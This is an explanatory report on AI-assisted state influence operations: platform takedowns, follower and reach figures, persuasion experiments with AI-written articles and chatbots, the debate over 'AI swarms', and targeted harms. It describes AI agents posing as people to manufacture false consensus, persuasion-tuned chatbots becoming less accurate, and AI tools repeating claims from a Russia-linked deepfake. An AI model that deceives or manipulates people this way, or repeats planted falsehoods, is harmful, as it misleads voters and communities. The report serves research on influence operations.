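The operators used AI to look for potential targets and to write posts, comments and articles in English and Urdu. They also used it to generate realistic videos of journalists who did not exist, and put them in interviews on the network's Pages. Meta thought this made the operation look like professional reporting that would otherwise have cost far more to produce.

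About 64,000 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages and 5,000 followed its Instagram accounts. The operators spent about $3,000 on advertising, mostly in Pakistani rupees. The currency is consistent with an operation run from Pakistan but doesn't show that the military ran it. Meta, which began investigating after another company shared information, has not published its evidence of military involvement. Even so, it named a specific military body, which is more precise than many of its attributions to Russia.

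Domestic networks like this one can matter more to the people they target than a foreign network with a few hundred followers. The government behind the accounts may control the police and courts that would investigate them. In April 2026, Google removed another 50 YouTube channels that supported Pakistan's military and government in English and Urdu. Google named no source country for these channels, so they don't count towards Pakistan's total in its bulletin.

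## How many people these networks reach, and whether they persuade

A country with many networks may still have little influence, because a network can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, a study by the British security research centre CREST, therefore separates effort, exposure and effect. It uses the word "estimating" because the available data are too poor to measure effects.

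Exposure and effect can be divided further into five measures. Output is what the operator produces, such as LKM's 8,913 articles. Reach is the number of people who see any of it. Engagement is what real people do in response, so a like from another fake account doesn't count. The fourth measure is change of opinion, and detecting it requires comparing people who saw the material with similar people who didn't. The fifth is change in a decision, such as a vote, which is harder still to trace because people usually have several reasons for what they decide.

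A network that scores high on one measure, such as views, may still score low on another, such as engagement. OpenAI found that typical posts on X from STORM-2035, an Iranian operation whose accounts posed as Latinos, got 150 to 350 views but no likes, shares or comments.

### Three follower counts

Meta counts the accounts that followed at least one of a network's Instagram accounts. Because it uses the same method each time, three of its 2026 cases can be compared:

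| Network | Instagram accounts removed | Followers | Followers per account removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network | 1,044 | About 248,000 | About 238 |
| Iranian network posing as Americans | 31 | About 79,400 | About 2,560 |
| Burke Institute | 8 | About 200 | 25 |

The Israeli network had the most followers, but the Iranian one had about 11 times as many per account. That ratio isn't a fair measure of skill, because many of the Israeli accounts existed only to comment on the main ones. Meta doesn't report how many main accounts there were. If there were 50 and they had all the followers, they would have averaged almost 5,000 each, nearly twice the Iranian figure.

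None of these totals measures how many real people the networks influenced. Fake accounts follow one another to look popular, but a network's own accounts may be only a small part of a large total. If all 1,044 Israeli accounts had followed one of the main accounts, they would have made up 0.4 per cent of the 248,000. Bought followers could make up much more, and Meta doesn't estimate how many of the followers in these three cases were genuine. Real followers may also never see a post, or may disagree with it.

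Follower counts can also understate reach, because people see posts from accounts they don't follow. Another Iranian network, aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa, had about 4,200 followers on Instagram and 12,800 on its Facebook Pages. But its accounts posing as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates also posted in local activists' Facebook groups, whose members aren't counted in either figure.

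### Comparing cases by Breakout category

The Breakout Scale rates how far material travelled, whatever the number of followers. Anthropic and OpenAI have rated these cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan tweets | STORM-2035, Chinese posts about data centres |
| Two | LKM, Malaysian platform, MEK | Bogus Bylines' comments |
| Three | Emirati officials, Iranian institutions, Bangladeshi videos | Burke Institute |
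| Four | Central African radio | Bogus Bylines' articles |
| Five | None | Dark Clark |

Few cases have both a rating and a follower count, because Meta reports follower counts without ratings and the AI companies mostly do the opposite. The Burke Institute has both. Despite having only about 400 followers on Meta's platforms, it was rated Category Three, largely because it was also active elsewhere.

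Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no genuine engagement. The content reached its largest real audiences through state media, including radio and global television, which had listeners and viewers before anyone used Claude. But one post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output, on a Sputnik Moldova Telegram channel, had only about 2,000 views.

### Experiments with AI-written articles

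Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by showing people propaganda and asking what they think. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults about claims from six covert propaganda articles, probably of Iranian or Russian origin. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person judged four claims without reading anything and two after reading an article. The article was either the original or a version written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

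Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 AI articles failed to make the intended point. When the researchers excluded them, the AI figure rose to 45.6 per cent, which was not significantly different from the figure for the original.

With better prompts and only the best of three articles on each topic, it reached 52.7 per cent. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the articles that had most persuaded the same respondents. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the experiment is now mainly evidence that even a weak model could write usable propaganda.

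In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real operation, the Russian-linked site DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began rewriting them with AI, and gave this away by publishing a notice that GPT-3 had generated one of the articles.

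The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones, and readers found the site no less credible.

AI may not explain all of this, because the operators changed their sources at about the same time, from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT to Fox News and a range of Russian state media. The study is good evidence that AI can raise output without making the articles less persuasive, but it doesn't show that more people read them.

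### Experiments with chatbots

Two large studies from 2025 tested conversations instead of articles. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues), almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by almost 16 points in the most persuasive set-up. Training and instructing a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger or giving it personal details about the participant. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

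The second study used 12 models across three elections. In the American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Both studies compared their results with older research on the effects of campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models directly against standard campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

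### From an experiment to a feed

These effects would probably be much smaller on social media. Survey participants are paid to read an article or hold a conversation, and researchers usually ask for their views right afterwards. People scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's post, and may see an opposing one seconds later. Most of the claims Goldstein and colleagues tested were also fairly obscure, and someone with no opinion about Saudi funding for the US-Mexico border wall is easier to persuade than someone with a settled view on abortion.

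A rough calculation suggests that how many people a post persuades depends heavily on its reach. Suppose a post gets 250 views, the middle of the range for STORM-2035, and one viewer in ten reads it carefully. If those 25 people responded as Goldstein and colleagues' participants did to GPT-3's articles, about five more of them would agree with the claim than if they had not seen the post. The share of careful readers is a guess, and five is probably too high because a short post makes a weaker case than an article. Even if better writing doubled the effect, the operator would gain far less than by getting the post in front of 100,000 people.

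Hiding the AI could help the operator. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, notes that arguments can become less persuasive when they are labelled as AI-generated. The MEK's AI impersonation of a real activist is the case closest to the chatbot experiments. His contacts may have been more trusting than paid participants, because they thought they were talking to someone they knew. Nobody has measured whether the conversations changed their views.

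### Field evidence from 2026

The best recent evidence from outside the laboratory concerns Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories, often about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Its operators publish a story online and have influencers share it in communities likely to believe it, until real users repeat it. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, described their new research on the campaign in an interview with Tech Policy Press (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*).

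The researchers followed 11 stories over a year and a half, including false claims that Zelenskyy had bought a Bugatti and that his wife had spent a fortune on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so they could count posts on X containing both words and compare the number with that from the weeks before the story appeared. On average, the story accounted for about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the following week.

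That is a large share for an invented story, but the count would also include posts by people who mocked or corrected it, and by any fake accounts that repeated it. The 11 stories were well documented, so they were probably more successful than the campaign's average story. Linvill argues that the campaign aims to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, and that politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion. The 8 per cent supports the first part of that argument, but it doesn't show that any politician made this mistake.

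Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, repeated one of the network's claims. It also reports that the network produced fake stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. Higher output may have given the network more chances of having a story repeated by someone prominent, but the reach in these cases came from the existing audiences of influencers and a vice-president.

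A Facebook experiment tested something closer to what amplification accounts do. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports that researchers showed roughly a million users posts that already had two comments. The comments affected how people responded to the posts, most strongly in conservative areas, where engagement was already lowest. The study shows that a few strangers' comments can matter under ordinary conditions, which is what the operators of the "Mother-Child" network were counting on. But the comments came from real users, so the study doesn't show that AI could write equally effective ones.

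CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* estimated that 293,666 Bluesky users had seen posts carrying Iranian narratives about the war, and that these posts were shared about 41 per cent more than others. These figures measure reach and engagement, not persuasion. The narratives may have spread because many users already opposed the war, and those who repeated them were not necessarily working for Iran.

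### Can fake accounts create an audience?

Researchers disagree about how much difference cheap AI-generated personas make. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued early on that AI only lowers the cost of producing disinformation, and that the difficulty has always been distributing it. On this view, an operator who lacks readers won't gain them by producing more articles.

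Much of the evidence since then fits this view. Graphika found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, although researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. The American military also seems to have concluded that it needed better distribution. Its fake accounts had struggled to find an audience. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) reports that after researchers exposed the accounts in 2022, the military moved towards buying advertisements, which reached millions of people and drew real reactions.

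Schroeder, Cha and more than a dozen other researchers take the opposite view in a 2026 *Science* article on "AI swarms". An earlier version, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), describes groups of AI agents that could coordinate, join communities and adapt to their members. The researchers' main concern is false consensus, because people often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others around them seem to think. If 40 apparently unconnected members of a neighbourhood group come to agree over several months, the other members may change their views, or stop voicing them, without reading any persuasive articles.

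The disagreement depends largely on whether personas can find an audience on their own. A persona in an existing group can reach its members without having followers. Low follower counts are therefore weak evidence against the swarm argument, and the Facebook experiment supports one step of that argument. But a swarm would still have to get its accounts into the group and keep them there. Meta considers platform defences a bottleneck for AI-enabled operations, but warns that the defenders' advantage probably won't last indefinitely.

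Little direct evidence supports the rest of the swarm argument. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, campaigns that combine people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones because effective operations still depend on local networks. IntelEye's agents drew little engagement.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which participants, placed in grids of 25, chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Groups that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human groups. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because the operators of a swarm would also try to reduce disagreement, by moving everyone towards their own position. The researchers call their findings preliminary,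 and they didn't test agents with a hidden sponsor.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta takes a position between the two sides. She judges that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. This position best fits the published evidence. Production has clearly become cheaper, and the experiments show that AI can persuade people who give it their attention, but nobody has yet shown that a network of generated personas changed opinion in a real community.

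Such a study would need to compare groups that fake accounts had joined with similar groups they had not. Platforms could do this with their own records, but outsiders mostly can't. DiResta's *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026) describes how shrinking access to data makes even simple claims about bot activity hard to check.

### Harm without a large audience

Some operations need to reach only a few people. A smear shortly before a vote can do damage if it reaches undecided voters, or if the candidate has to spend the last days of the campaign denying it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that the video had links to Russia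 and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated claims from it.

A voter who doubted the video and asked a chatbot about it could therefore have had it confirmed by an apparently neutral source. This also complicates the argument about distribution, because an operator who gets a false claim into a chatbot's answers can reach people who never saw the original post. There is no public estimate of how many voters received such an answer or changed their vote because of it. The same is true of the smears in the French municipal elections, where investigators found that few people had seen the material.

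An influence operation could do serious harm without reaching the public. A journalist who receives hundreds of threats can be frightened into silence even if nobody else reads them. The China-based operator who targeted Uyghurs planned to have many accounts report journalists to the platforms at once, which could have led the platforms to suspend the journalists. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone was arrested or silenced as a result of either plan.

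False testimony to an institution is similar, because a few officials can act on it for everyone else. If the speeches that the Emirati operator prepared for the UN Human Rights Council had shaped one sentence in a resolution, that could have mattered more than a million views on X. Unlike most changes of opinion, this influence might leave a written trace, since the Council's later debates and resolutions could repeat claims from the speeches.
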